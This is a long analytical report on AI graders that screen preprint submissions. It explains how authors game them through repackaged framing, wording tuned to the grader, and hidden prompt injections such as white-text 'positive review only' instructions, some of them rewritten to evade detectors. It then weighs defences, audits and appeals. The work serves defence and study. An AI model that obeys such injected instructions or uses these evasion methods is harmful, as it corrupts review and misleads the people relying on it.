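Keeping the model secret makes rehearsal less accurate, which should keep out some papers. Suppose a server holds back papers that score below 4, and repackaging for the exact grader adds 1.47 points, the average that Yang and colleagues found with Sonnet 4. A paper that starts at 3.0 would reach 4.47 and pass. If the author rehearsed on a substitute model and only 62% of the gain carried over, the paper would reach 3.91 and be held back. Secrecy would therefore stop papers that start between about 2.5 and 3.1. Papers that start higher would pass either way, including one that starts at 3.8, the average in that experiment.

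The model's identity is also hard to keep secret. Engineers, moderators and the vendor's staff may all know it, and one of them could reveal it. Baumann and colleagues found that each model reuses its own stock phrases, so written reasons for a decision might also reveal which model the server uses. Authors could run candidate models on their own papers and see which one's writing is most like the server's. The server could send only a verdict, but then authors with sound papers would not know what to dispute. After a leak, the server would have to choose another model, set a new pass mark and repeat its accuracy tests.

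Authors who cannot identify the model can tune a paper against several likely candidates, as Eisenhofer and colleagues did with their eight substitutes. At the price Li and colleagues paid per review, a search as long as Kaneko's would cost about $17 on one model and about $51 on three. A company that edits papers could also learn which kinds of edit help by pooling its customers' results. Any one verdict reveals little, but a thousand customers who each submitted 24 papers a year would receive 24,000 verdicts from the real grader. Secrecy would therefore most hinder authors with little money or time, including honest ones who want to know why the screen held their paper.

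A server could make substitutes less useful by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own moderation records and keeping the new weights private, so that authors have no exact copy to test edits on. There is some evidence that specialised judges are harder to fool. Raina and colleagues found that UniEval, a model fine-tuned to assess summaries, was much more resistant than the general-purpose judges they attacked, although they could still raise its fluency scores somewhat. None of these experiments tested whether edits tuned on a public model also work on a privately fine-tuned version of it.

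Security engineers usually assume that an attacker will learn how a system works, and rely only on a secret key that is easy to replace. A grader's identity is a poor key because, unlike a password, it is useful even when guessed only approximately. Authors who used a model that only resembled the grader still got more than half of the gain on average. A server should therefore decide what the grader is used for and where to set the pass mark as if authors already had a copy, and count any protection from secrecy as a bonus.

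## Hardening the screen and what each defence costs

A preprint server can make its grader harder to game by changing what the grader reads, how it judges, or how much authors learn from it. Most defences address only one kind of gaming, and several are still proposals.

| Defence | Gaming it addresses | Tests on papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only visible text | Hidden instructions | None that measured scores |
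| A separate detector | Hidden instructions | Yes |
| Paraphrasing before grading | Wording tuned to the grader | Yes |
| Checking how predictable the reviews are | Wording tuned to the grader | A weak trend, no working detector |
| Grading claims and evidence | Favourable framing | None on repackaged papers |
| Several unlike models | Edits tuned to one model | Indirect |
| Training on gamed papers | The kind used in training | Only for hidden instructions |
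| Less feedback, fewer attempts | Repeated search | None |

### Instructions hidden in papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 arXiv preprints contained instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white or microscopic type, so people could not see them, but a program that extracts text from a PDF reads every character whatever its colour. *Nature* found 18 such preprints, all related to computer science, according to Smithsonian magazine.

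Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance and two to do both. The other three outlined strengths for the model to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The same searches found none on four other preprint servers. The true number may be higher, because authors could add an instruction for a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly. They would have a reason to leave it in if a server announced that it used an automated grader.

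One author defended hiding instructions as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubts this, because a real trap would make the model do something odd that didn't help the author. Yang and colleagues report that most conferences now ban hidden instructions and reject papers that contain them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, that AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, treats them as misconduct. A preprint server could easily adopt the same rule, since moderators can recognise a hidden instruction much more reliably than an overstated claim.

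The effect of hidden instructions depends on the model. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that they raised average ratings from 5.3 to 8.0 out of 10. *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues) tested them on 400 conference papers. GPT-4o mini gave more high scores, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores hardly changed. GPT-4o mini also detected the instruction in one paper and gave it a 1.

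An author can also have a model rewrite the instruction in response to the grader's reviews. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for up to three rounds in *Give a Positive Review Only*. On 100 ICLR papers, the rewriting raised the average score DeepSeek gave from 7.06 to a perfect 10, and the average GPT-5 gave from 5.73 to 6.99.

The most direct defence is to give the model only what a person can see. The server turns each page into an image and has the model read that, so white text never reaches it. Lin suggests a related check that compares the text extracted from the file with the text a recognition program reads from the image. A moderator can then review any words that appear in only one version. This check can flag innocent papers, because text recognition garbles some equations and some files contain invisible text for ordinary reasons, such as the searchable layer behind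 a scanned page. An author could respond by putting the instruction in a figure or disguising it as an ordinary sentence.

Zhou and colleagues tested a detector instead. They first had DeepSeek look for instructions and score the paper in one step. It found 99 of 100, and the average score fell from 10 to 7.27, close to the original 7.06. But 25 papers still scored over 1.5 points too high, and 17 scored over 1.5 points too low. Separate calls worked better, with one finding and removing the instruction and another grading the cleaned paper. The best version of this detector caught 97 instructions, left three papers with inflated scores and scored none over 1.5 points too low.

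The instructions in these tests weren't written to evade the detector. When Zhou and colleagues generated instructions designed to avoid detection, the single-step version caught only 24 of 100. They don't report testing the two-step version this way. All the papers in these tests contained instructions, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag a paper without any. At arXiv's September volume, a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 400 papers wrongly flagged each month.

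### Paraphrasing and perplexity

Removing hidden text does not protect against wording that an author has tuned to the grader. Kaneko, whose search found abstracts that raised scores, also tried paraphrasing them again before grading. This removed part of the gain, as expected if a high score depends on exact wording.

Because a server wouldn't know which passages an author had tuned, Kaneko also paraphrased between one and ten random paragraphs outside the abstract. This reduced the gain less, although the reduction grew with the number of paragraphs. The tuned abstract was unchanged, so it is unclear why the gain fell. The abstract's wording may raise the score only alongside the original body text, or paraphrasing body text may lower any paper's score. Paraphrasing unedited papers in the same way would help show which explanation is right.

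Rewriting a whole paper cost Baumann and colleagues about $0.25, so paraphrasing every arXiv submission at that price would cost about $10,000 a month. A paraphrase can also change a claim by accident, and an author could fairly object that the grader had judged sentences they never wrote. Paraphrasing would also do little about framing, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep an author's description of two datasets as "complementary data regimes". Reframing raised scores more than polishing did in the repackaging experiment, so authors could rely on reframing alone.

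Kaneko's other suggestion is to monitor the perplexity of the grader's reviews. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* words, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>))

where *p*(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability the model assigned to word *i* after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and strange prose a high one.

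Checking the paper's perplexity wouldn't expose this attack, because Kaneko's search discards any abstract with a perplexity more than 1.2 times the original's. But the perplexity of the reviews rose slightly as the score gains grew. Their tone hardly changed, so Kaneko suggests that a high score attached to a lukewarm review might also be a warning sign.

Neither idea is a working detector yet. Kaneko compared each review with a review of the same paper before editing, but a server normally has only the edited version. It would have to compare the review with reviews of other papers, and ordinary differences in topic and style could easily hide a slight increase. An author with a copy of the grader could also discard any draft that produced an unusual review.

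Hidden instructions may be easier to detect, because they can make repeated ratings of a paper agree unusually closely. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model review each paper four times. On 140 papers, an attack reduced the average standard deviation of the four ratings from 0.88 to 0.09, and all four were usually 6. Their defence had succeeded on all 140, so the pattern may be weaker on other papers. Close agreement can also occur without an attack, because some models give the same paper nearly the same score every time.

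### Grading claims and evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that a grader should judge a paper's soundness from its methods, experiments and results before it judges the writing. To do this, one model could list the paper's claims and the evidence for each, and a second model could use only that list to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. Ideally, the first model would restate a phrase like "complementary data regimes" as "tested on two datasets". Wang and colleagues describe a system, DeepReviewer 2.0, that already produces a record of claims, evidence and risks. It ties each criticism to a place in the paper, so a moderator could check the criticism without reading the whole paper.

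Neither team reports testing this kind of grader on repackaged papers. The first model still has to read the prose, so it might copy the author's framing into the list. For instance, an old result restated as a formal proposition would probably enter the list as a proved claim. Authors could also narrow their claims until the evidence supported them, but that would be a good outcome for a preprint server.

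The second model may also judge papers poorly. Wang and colleagues summarise an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych (2026), who made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. They broke the support for a scientific claim in 391 versions and made edits that left the soundness intact in the other 540. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. A shorter, tidier input might help, but a model that can't judge whether evidence supports a claim may still be unable to when given a list. A preprint server could run the same experiment on its own grader.

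Even a perfect judge of the list would pass invented results if they supported the claims. Code and logs would make results harder to invent, as they did in the audits of automated research. But honest authors would need time to prepare them, and some fields have none to submit.

### Several unlike models

On Hacker News, a user called naasking suggested using two AIs that don't share the same weaknesses, backed by random human checks and bans. The benefit of a second model depends on how independent its errors are. Suppose an edited paper fools each of two graders with probability *q*, and the correlation between the two outcomes is ρ. The probability that it fools both is

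*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

If a paper has a 30% chance (*q*) of fooling each grader and the graders' errors are independent, it fools both 9% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it fools both 19.5% of the time.

Nobody has measured that correlation for edited papers, but the errors are clearly not independent. In Kaneko's experiment, abstracts tuned to one grader raised its average score from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.5. Other graders gave the same abstracts 3.2 to 3.8, so about a third to three fifths of the gain transferred to them. A second model would still remove some of the advantage, at least until authors tuned their papers to both.

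A second grader would also make the server wrongly hold more papers. If each grader wrongly objects to 5% of sound papers and the server holds a paper when either objects, it will hold 9.75% of sound papers if the graders' errors are independent, or 7.4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Greater independence makes the graders harder to game but increases wrongful holds. Averaging the scores would avoid some of these holds, but a high score from a grader that had been fooled could then offset a low score from one that hadn't.

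The second check can be a program rather than a language model, such as one that looks up references or tests whether a reported average is possible. Confident prose doesn't affect its results, so its errors should have little in common with a grader's.

### Training on gamed papers

A server that has the grader's weights can train it to resist known attacks. Xin and colleagues did this by setting two models against each other. The attacker, a small language model, writes 8 to 12 sentences of instructions for each paper and earns a reward equal to the rise in the paper's score. The reviewer then reads both the clean paper and the attacked one. Training teaches it to respond to the attacked paper with the review it wrote of the clean paper, *y*<sup>+</sup>, and not the review that the attack produced, *y*<sup>−</sup>. For each pair of reviews, it minimises

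log(1 + e<sup>−β*d*</sup>), where *d* = log[π(*y*<sup>+</sup>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>)] − log[π(*y*<sup>−</sup>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>)]

Here π is the probability that the reviewer now assigns to a review of the attacked paper, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability it assigned before this round of training, and β controls how strongly a change between the two affects the loss. The loss falls as the clean review becomes more likely relative to the manipulated one. The attacker then trains against the improved reviewer, and the cycle repeats.

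Xin and colleagues trained a reviewer on 500 NeurIPS papers and tested it on 1,286 ICLR papers. The table shows the share of papers ICLR rejected that the reviewer would have accepted.

| Attacker | No defence | One round of training | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | – | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |

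Repeated training removed between two fifths and about half of the damage. Against the two Qwen attackers, most of the improvement came from the first round. The reviewer also got no worse at judging clean papers. But the procedure ends with the reviewer's training, and a determined author could then look for new ways to fool it.

Xin and colleagues also tried PromptGuard 2, a ready-made detector, and rejected any paper in which it flagged a section. This cut the acceptance rate for weak papers to 10.6% but rejected 88.1% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. They call this severe over-blocking, but they ran the comparison on papers with planted instructions, so many of those rejections may have been correct detections. The 88.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would treat honest authors.

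None of this training covered rewording. A server could try to extend it by pairing original papers with repackaged versions and training the grader to score them alike. But Yang and colleagues point out that the same edit can clarify one paper and oversell another. A grader trained to ignore every change in presentation might also ignore useful explanations, or learn to give every paper a similar score. The training set would therefore also need edits like Dycke and Gurevych's, which break the support for a claim and should lower the score.

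### Less feedback and fewer attempts

Repackaging uses the text of the grader's reviews, and Kaneko's search uses its scores. A server could withhold both by returning only a pass or a hold, and it could limit how often each author can submit. At arXiv's present cap, one author would need 85 years to get the 2,048 reviews in Kaneko's search. But authors can test their papers on other models, and they could pool their submissions with co-authors. Hidden instructions need at most a few attempts, so the cap would do little to stop them.

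None of the experiments on papers measured how much protection a server gains by withholding the grader's feedback. Without feedback, an author whose sound paper is held doesn't know what to fix. The server could help by reporting specific failures, such as a reference that doesn't exist, while still withholding the score and any general comments. The author would learn what to correct but very little about how the grader responds to prose.

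### Could an unfoolable filter write research?

In the exchange with naasking, wizzwizz4 argued that a moderation system nobody could fool "could be wired up backwards as a generation system" for worthwhile research. By this argument, the lack of such a generator means that no such moderation system exists.

The simplest way to run a filter backwards is to have a model write papers until one passes. The argument then needs four premises:

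1. The filter passes only worthwhile papers.
2. It passes at least some of the worthwhile papers that the model can write.
3. The model writes such papers often enough for the search to be affordable.
4. Nobody has a system that generates worthwhile research.

The second premise rules out a filter that is unfoolable because it rejects everything. The third concerns cost. If each attempt costs *c* to write and check, and a fraction *p* of attempts pass, the search costs an average of *c*/*p* per passing paper. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would produce a worthwhile paper for $10,000. If it succeeds once in a trillion tries, the cost is $10 trillion, however good the filter is. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, anyone with a computer can check that two large primes multiply to a given number, but finding those primes from the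 number alone may be infeasible.

Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting the first premise, because software can check every step of a proof. These checkers existed for decades but led to little mathematics, because nothing could propose good proofs often enough. Language models now can, so the fourth premise no longer holds in this field. But a proof checker tests only whether a theorem is true, so it accepts trivial theorems as readily as important ones.

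In experimental work, a filter that reads only the paper can't even judge whether it is true. If one scientist ran an experiment and somebody else invented the same numbers, their manuscripts could be identical. The filter would have to treat them alike, so it can be fooled unless it rejects both. Running it backwards to generate papers would produce plausible accounts of experiments that nobody had done. This is a better reason than wizzwizz4's to doubt that a text-only screen could be impossible to fool, because it doesn't depend on what anyone can generate.

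The argument says much less about imperfect filters. Suppose a filter passes 90% of good papers and 1% of bad ones. If one in 1,000 machine-written papers is good, only about 8% of those that pass will be good:

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

This filter would make a poor generator but an excellent screen for a server where 80% of submissions are good, because 99.7% of those that pass would be good.

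Authors can change those figures by searching for bad papers that pass. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of passing, someone with a private copy of the filter needs about 100 attempts on average to find one. Someone limited to 24 real submissions a year has a 21% chance of getting at least one through. An imperfect filter can therefore be useful as long as searching is hard enough.

People already train models to produce work that an imperfect filter will rate highly. Wang and colleagues describe a judge trained on preferences derived from citations and used as the reward for a second model, which generates research ideas. The ideas have mostly been assessed by language models, so it isn't clear how many are good.

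wizzwizz4 also claimed that anyone can generate junk that passes a filter built on the same technology, and that the contest may make junk harder for people to recognise. The comparison was with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes while another learns to spot them. "Always" is too strong, because a filter may have tools or information that the author lacks. The warning about people is more convincing. If a screen catches clumsy fakes and misses polished ones, moderators will see a larger share of polished ones among the papers that pass.

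### Making real improvement the cheaper option

A filter that can be fooled is good enough for a preprint server if fooling it takes more effort than doing better research. Strategic classification is the study of such problems, where people know how a rule will sort them and can change what it measures.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule *f*. A person with features *x* then changes them to whatever *y* maximises

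*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

where *f*(*y*) is the value of the resulting verdict and *c* is the cost of the change. If posting a paper is worth $20 to its author, the author will pay for any edit under $20 that gets it past the screen. A designer who expects this can raise the pass mark. If repackaging adds 1.2 points, for example, the mark could go from 4 to 5.2. But then the screen would hold a sound paper that scored 4.5 because its author hadn't repackaged it.

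In that model, every change counts as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, let people choose between activities that improve them and activities that improve only what the rule measures, as when a student can study or cheat. Their central result is that a rule can encourage an activity only if no other mix of activities produces equally good measurements for less effort.

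A grader that adds everything up into one score currently fails this test for small gains, because hardly any experiment is as cheap as Li and colleagues' $1 search. Research can become the better option only when a paper is far below the pass mark, because after a few rounds repackaging stops helping papers with concrete gaps in their evidence.

A server could set separate requirements that good prose can't offset, for example that references exist and that any code the paper relies on runs. An author who fails one has to fix the problem or fabricate something, and a convincing fabrication may take more work than the fix. Automated tools are making fabrication easier, so the server would have to keep checking whether it still takes more work.

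Withholding feedback makes gaming harder, but it also makes honest improvement harder, because authors have to guess what is wrong. Feedback that identifies the step where a proof fails makes the proof easier to repair, whereas a comment that the contribution seems modest mostly encourages a bolder abstract.

Some submitters have no research to improve. Turning a chatbot's new theory of the universe into real physics would take years, and no screen can make that easier than gaming the screen. The server can only try to ensure that getting such a paper through takes more effort than posting it is worth to the submitter.

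## Running the screen: errors, appeals and audits

Even a well-defended screen makes mistakes, and at arXiv's volume a small error rate affects thousands of papers a month. Suppose that 20% of the 40,363 submissions in September 2026 were unfit to post, and that a screen caught 80% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the sound papers. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a preprint server.

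The screen would catch about 6,458 unfit papers and pass 1,615. It would also flag 1,615 sound papers, so one flag in five would be wrong. The two figures of 1,615 happen to match because a fifth of 20% and a twentieth of 80% are both 4%. The table shows what would happen if authors learned to game the grader and halved its catch rate. The hours are based on a moderator spending ten minutes on each flagged paper.

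| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit papers caught | 6,458 | 3,229 |
| Unfit papers passed | 1,615 | 4,844 |
| Sound papers flagged | 1,615 | 1,615 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 33% |
| Share of passed papers that are unfit | 5% | 14% |
| Hours to check the flags | 1,345 | 807 |

When authors game their scores, three times as many unfit papers pass the screen, but the moderators' queue shrinks by 40%. An operator who judged the screen by queue length would think it had improved.

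arXiv has between 150 and 300 volunteer moderators, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints*, so 1,345 hours would cost each of them between four and a half and nine hours a month. Skimming all 40,363 papers for two minutes each would take just as long. A screen that flags a fifth of papers therefore saves no time if a proper check takes five times as long as a skim. It does save time if moderators would have given the suspicious papers a longer look anyway.

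### Where to set the pass mark

The share of wrong flags depends heavily on the share of submissions that are unfit. Moderators at engrXiv, an engineering server, declined roughly half of submissions in 2025, according to its *wrap of 2025* (2025). If half of all submissions were unfit, 6% of the same grader's flags would be wrong, compared with 54% if 5% were unfit.

The example also assumes a very good grader. If the scores of sound and unfit papers form two bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of unfit papers while flagging 5% of sound ones requires an AUC of about 0.96. The AI reviews at ICLR 2026 predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71. A grader that weak would catch about 1,570 unfit papers while flagging 1,615 sound ones. Papers unfit for a preprint server should be easier to recognise than papers rejected by a selective conference, but an operator would have to show that.

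The same bell curves show what happens as the pass mark rises.

| Sound papers flagged | Unfit papers caught | Unfit papers passed | Hours to check flags | Unfit papers passed after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 323 (1%) | 4,550 | 3,523 | 812 | 6,660 |
| 1,615 (5%) | 6,458 | 1,615 | 1,345 | 4,844 |
| 3,229 (10%) | 7,151 | 921 | 1,730 | 3,683 |

Moving from 1% to 5% adds about two wrong flags for every three extra unfit papers caught. Moving from 5% to 10% adds more than two wrong flags for every extra unfit paper caught. A server whose moderators confirm each flag might choose 5%, but one that refuses papers automatically has reason to stay at 1% or below.

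In this model, the catch rate halves if the scores of unfit papers rise by about 1.1 standard deviations. Repackaging raised scores by 1.21 points on average, which would be enough to halve it if unfit papers' scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The operator could raise the pass mark until the screen caught 80% of unfit papers again, but the screen would then flag 29% of sound papers, or about 9,400 a month.

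### Appeals with something at stake

On Hacker News, naasking suggested combining two unlike models with random human checks and long bans for anyone who submitted adversarial inputs, meaning text written to fool the models. wizzwizz4 asked how anyone would know an input was adversarial. naasking replied that attempts to give the model instructions are easy to spot and that nothing else was particularly concerning.

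The repackaging experiments are evidence against that reply. A repackaged paper is just a confidently written one, and an honest author might have written it that way unaided. A server could fairly ban people for hiding instructions in a paper, but not for writing a persuasive introduction.

The two also disagreed about how to correct the screen's mistakes. wizzwizz4 thought people would have to check every rejected paper, unless arXiv was willing to lose something like 5% of genuine research. naasking thought people would need to check only the papers whose authors appealed.

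If the screen refused papers outright, and half of the wrongly refused authors and a tenth of the rightly refused authors appealed, moderators would receive about 1,450 appeals a month instead of 8,073 flags. At half an hour each, the appeals would take 727 hours, compared with 1,345 for checking every flag. But the server would lose 807 sound papers a month because their authors did not appeal.

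To discourage hopeless appeals, naasking suggested a donation that arXiv would refund only if the appeal succeeded. The alternative was a ban after each failed appeal, lasting one month, then three, then nine, then 27. If posting the paper is worth *V* to its author, the deposit is *D*, and the author believes the appeal will succeed with probability *q*, appealing is worthwhile when

*q* > *D* / (*V* + *D*)

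If the deposit is $50 and the paper is worth $200 to its author, the author should appeal when they think the chance of success, *q*, is above 20%. But *q* measures the author's confidence, not the paper's soundness. Someone convinced that Einstein was wrong will pay the deposit, while a doctoral student with a sound paper may take the refusal as a sign that the paper is bad and not appeal.

Money also matters more to some authors than to others. In another Hacker News thread, bloppe proposed a refundable deposit on submissions themselves. An editor replied that their journal charges nothing so that a wide range of people can submit, including PhD students in poorer countries.

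wizzwizz4 objected that penalties would have a chilling effect on appeals and distort the figures that people need to tell whether a problem exists. If a deposit cut the share of wrongly refused authors who appeal from half to a quarter, successful appeals would fall from 807 to 404 a month. The screen would look twice as accurate while making exactly as many mistakes.

wizzwizz4 also pointed to *A Fine Is a Price*, in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began fining them for it. Authors might likewise come to see the deposit as the price of a second review. If there had to be a stake, wizzwizz4 preferred to make a losing author find new endorsers. That would cost no money, but it would be harder for authors with few contacts.

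wizzwizz4 has the better argument about penalties for appealing. The random manual reviews naasking suggests are still a good idea, because authors can't influence which papers get one.

### arXiv's appeals and sanctions

arXiv's procedure is close to the one wizzwizz4 defended. *Appealing a moderation decision*, its guidance for authors, lists no deposit and no penalty for losing. Authors must explain why moderators should reconsider and describe the research in detail. An appellate moderator then considers the appeal alongside the original decision, usually within two weeks. A denial is final, and arXiv gives no detailed reasons for it.

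wizzwizz4 had described appeals as a remedy for procedural errors or changed circumstances, but arXiv also lets authors argue about a paper's content. The process can carry a cost too, because arXiv sometimes won't consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper.

An automated screen would strain the appeals system. Appellate moderators handle appeals on top of their other duties, and 1,450 appeals a month would mean about 48 a day. Withholding detailed reasons would also make a wrong flag harder to dispute.

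arXiv's sanctions follow a stricter standard of proof than any score could meet. Its one-year ban requires verified evidence that nobody checked a model's output. If a server banned authors whenever a grader flagged them, the 5% error rate would punish the authors of 1,615 sound papers in a month.

Verification is slow, though. Reese Richardson, a research integrity specialist at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that judging each case and answering appeals would probably be onerous even if arXiv pursued only a small fraction of offenders. Punishing only some offenders saves time but weakens the deterrent. If arXiv banned one offender in 50 for a year, the penalty would average about a week of lost access per offender.

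ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* argues that joint responsibility seems harsh when it means banning dozens or hundreds of co-authors for one person's invented reference. Sigurðsson has since told CERN Courier that arXiv would not suspend an entire team of thousands, but would let the collaboration find and discipline the person responsible, and might suspend that person as well. Joint responsibility also does not apply to people listed as authors without their consent.

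### What other platforms were weighing

arXiv's cap sharpened a wider debate about how to protect the scientific literature, as Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reported on 3 November. The cap had not reduced the total. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, its first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A co-authored paper counts only against the person who uploads it, as The Insider, a Russian news site, explained, so five collaborators can still submit ten papers a month between them.

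openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) commits the biology and medicine servers to using automated tools as only one input, with staff making every decision. Authors can appeal, and openRxiv promises to re-evaluate its tools regularly so that they do not flag work unfairly. It also reserves the right to limit how often some authors submit. These servers have not yet had a surge in submissions like arXiv's, so the policy has not been tested under the workload that makes automatic refusal tempting.

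At a NeurIPS track for position papers, a commercial detector gave 273 of 969 submissions the maximum score for AI-written text, according to NeurIPS. Audits had put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean less than one mistake in 969 papers, but the organisers still found the number of maximum scores surprisingly high. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Hullman, 2026) reports that the track decided to reject 18% of submissions without review because the detector had classed them as fully AI-generated. The detector's error rate concerns who or what wrote the text, so it doesn't measure how many of the rejected papers had a good argument.

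Mark Hahnel, who founded the research repository Figshare, would rather label papers than limit them. Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, points out that 100,000 papers with 1,000 useful contributions contain ten times as much useful work as 1,000 papers with 100. But somebody has to find that work, and authors who post unchecked papers leave the searching to others. Hahnel wants every contribution to carry a visible status, and wants AI to help authors check their work before they ask anyone else to.

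A label would make wrong flags less harmful, since readers could still open the paper, though busy readers may skip anything with a poor label. Checks before submission would catch honest mistakes, but they would also let authors test ways to raise their scores if the server used the same grader for its decisions.

### A routine for the operator

The operator can't tell how many unfit papers the screen misses by checking flags alone, so moderators also need to read a random sample of the papers that passed. Reading 500 papers a month at ten minutes each would take 83 hours. If 5% of passed papers were unfit, the sample would contain about 25 of them, and the operator could estimate that the screen catches between 74% and 87% of unfit papers. After the gaming in the example, the sample would contain about 68 unfit papers, a rise too large to attribute to chance.

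The auditors should not know which papers the grader flagged, so the operator should mix passed and flagged papers. Auditors also need a written definition of "unfit", because an unfit paper may contain no errors. Gault reported that arXiv's complaints include narrow, thin papers and single studies that authors have split into several.

A gamed paper has only about a 1.4% chance of being sampled, so the audit measures gaming but does little to deter it. The audit should also break down wrong flags by subject and type of author. An overall rate of 5% could mean that the grader flags 20% of sound papers in a field that supplies a tenth of all sound papers, and 3.3% in all other fields.

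The operator should repeat the gaming test after every change to the model, prompt, PDF converter or pass mark. Repeating it every few months is also worthwhile, even when nothing in the screen has changed, because authors will have newer models to write with.

Between tests, the operator can watch for drift by having the grader rescore the same 200 papers each month. Given the noise Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4, a 0.1-point change in the average would stand out. If these scores move, the grader has changed. If they hold steady while new submissions score higher, either the papers have improved or authors have learned to game the grader, and the auditors' ratings can help show which. An unusual number of papers just above the pass mark, with few just below it, would also suggest that authors are testing their papers on a grader before submitting.

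Convergence in style is harder to interpret. Each month, an operator could compute the average similarity between different papers in each subject, a measure that rose after laundering. But similarity could also rise because researchers everywhere now write with the same few language models. The operator should compare the trend with that of a similar server that doesn't use a grader, and attribute only the difference to the screen.

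Authors may also change what they study. Jessica Hullman argues that authors can game any automated policy that directs reviewers' attention, and that they neglect work the policy doesn't reward, such as better theory or exploratory research. She wants builders to state the assumptions about good science behind each check, so that a community can dispute them.

The server should include that statement in what it tells authors. It should also tell them that a model screened their paper, what it checked for, which specific fault a moderator confirmed and how to appeal. Publishing the audit results every month would let outsiders see whether the screen was getting worse. The server can do all of this without revealing the grader's weights.

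Before launching the screen, the operator should decide under what conditions to switch it off, while there is no pressure to keep it running. The limits below are examples, and a server would set its own.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 10% of audited passes are unfit, two months in a row | Moderators skim every paper again, and the grader only flags |
| More than half of the flags in one subject are wrong | Stop screening that subject |
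| Average score of the fixed papers moves by more than 0.2 points | Suspend the screen until it passes new accuracy and gaming tests |
| Flagged papers wait more than a week for a moderator | Raise no new flags until the queue clears |
| Flagged papers are unfit no more often than randomly chosen ones | Switch the screen off |

The gamed screen in the example would breach the first limit but not the last. Two thirds of the papers it flagged would still be bad, compared with one in five papers chosen at random, so moderators could keep using it to find bad papers, but they couldn't trust it to clear the others.

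Switching off the screen also requires people to take over its work. Scientific American once reported that arXiv had about 200 moderators for roughly 150 categories, and that each might deal with up to 30 papers a day. The load has since grown fastest in artificial intelligence, where moderators would find it hardest to do without a screen. The operator should arrange extra moderators for the busiest subjects in advance, or accept that papers there will wait longer.
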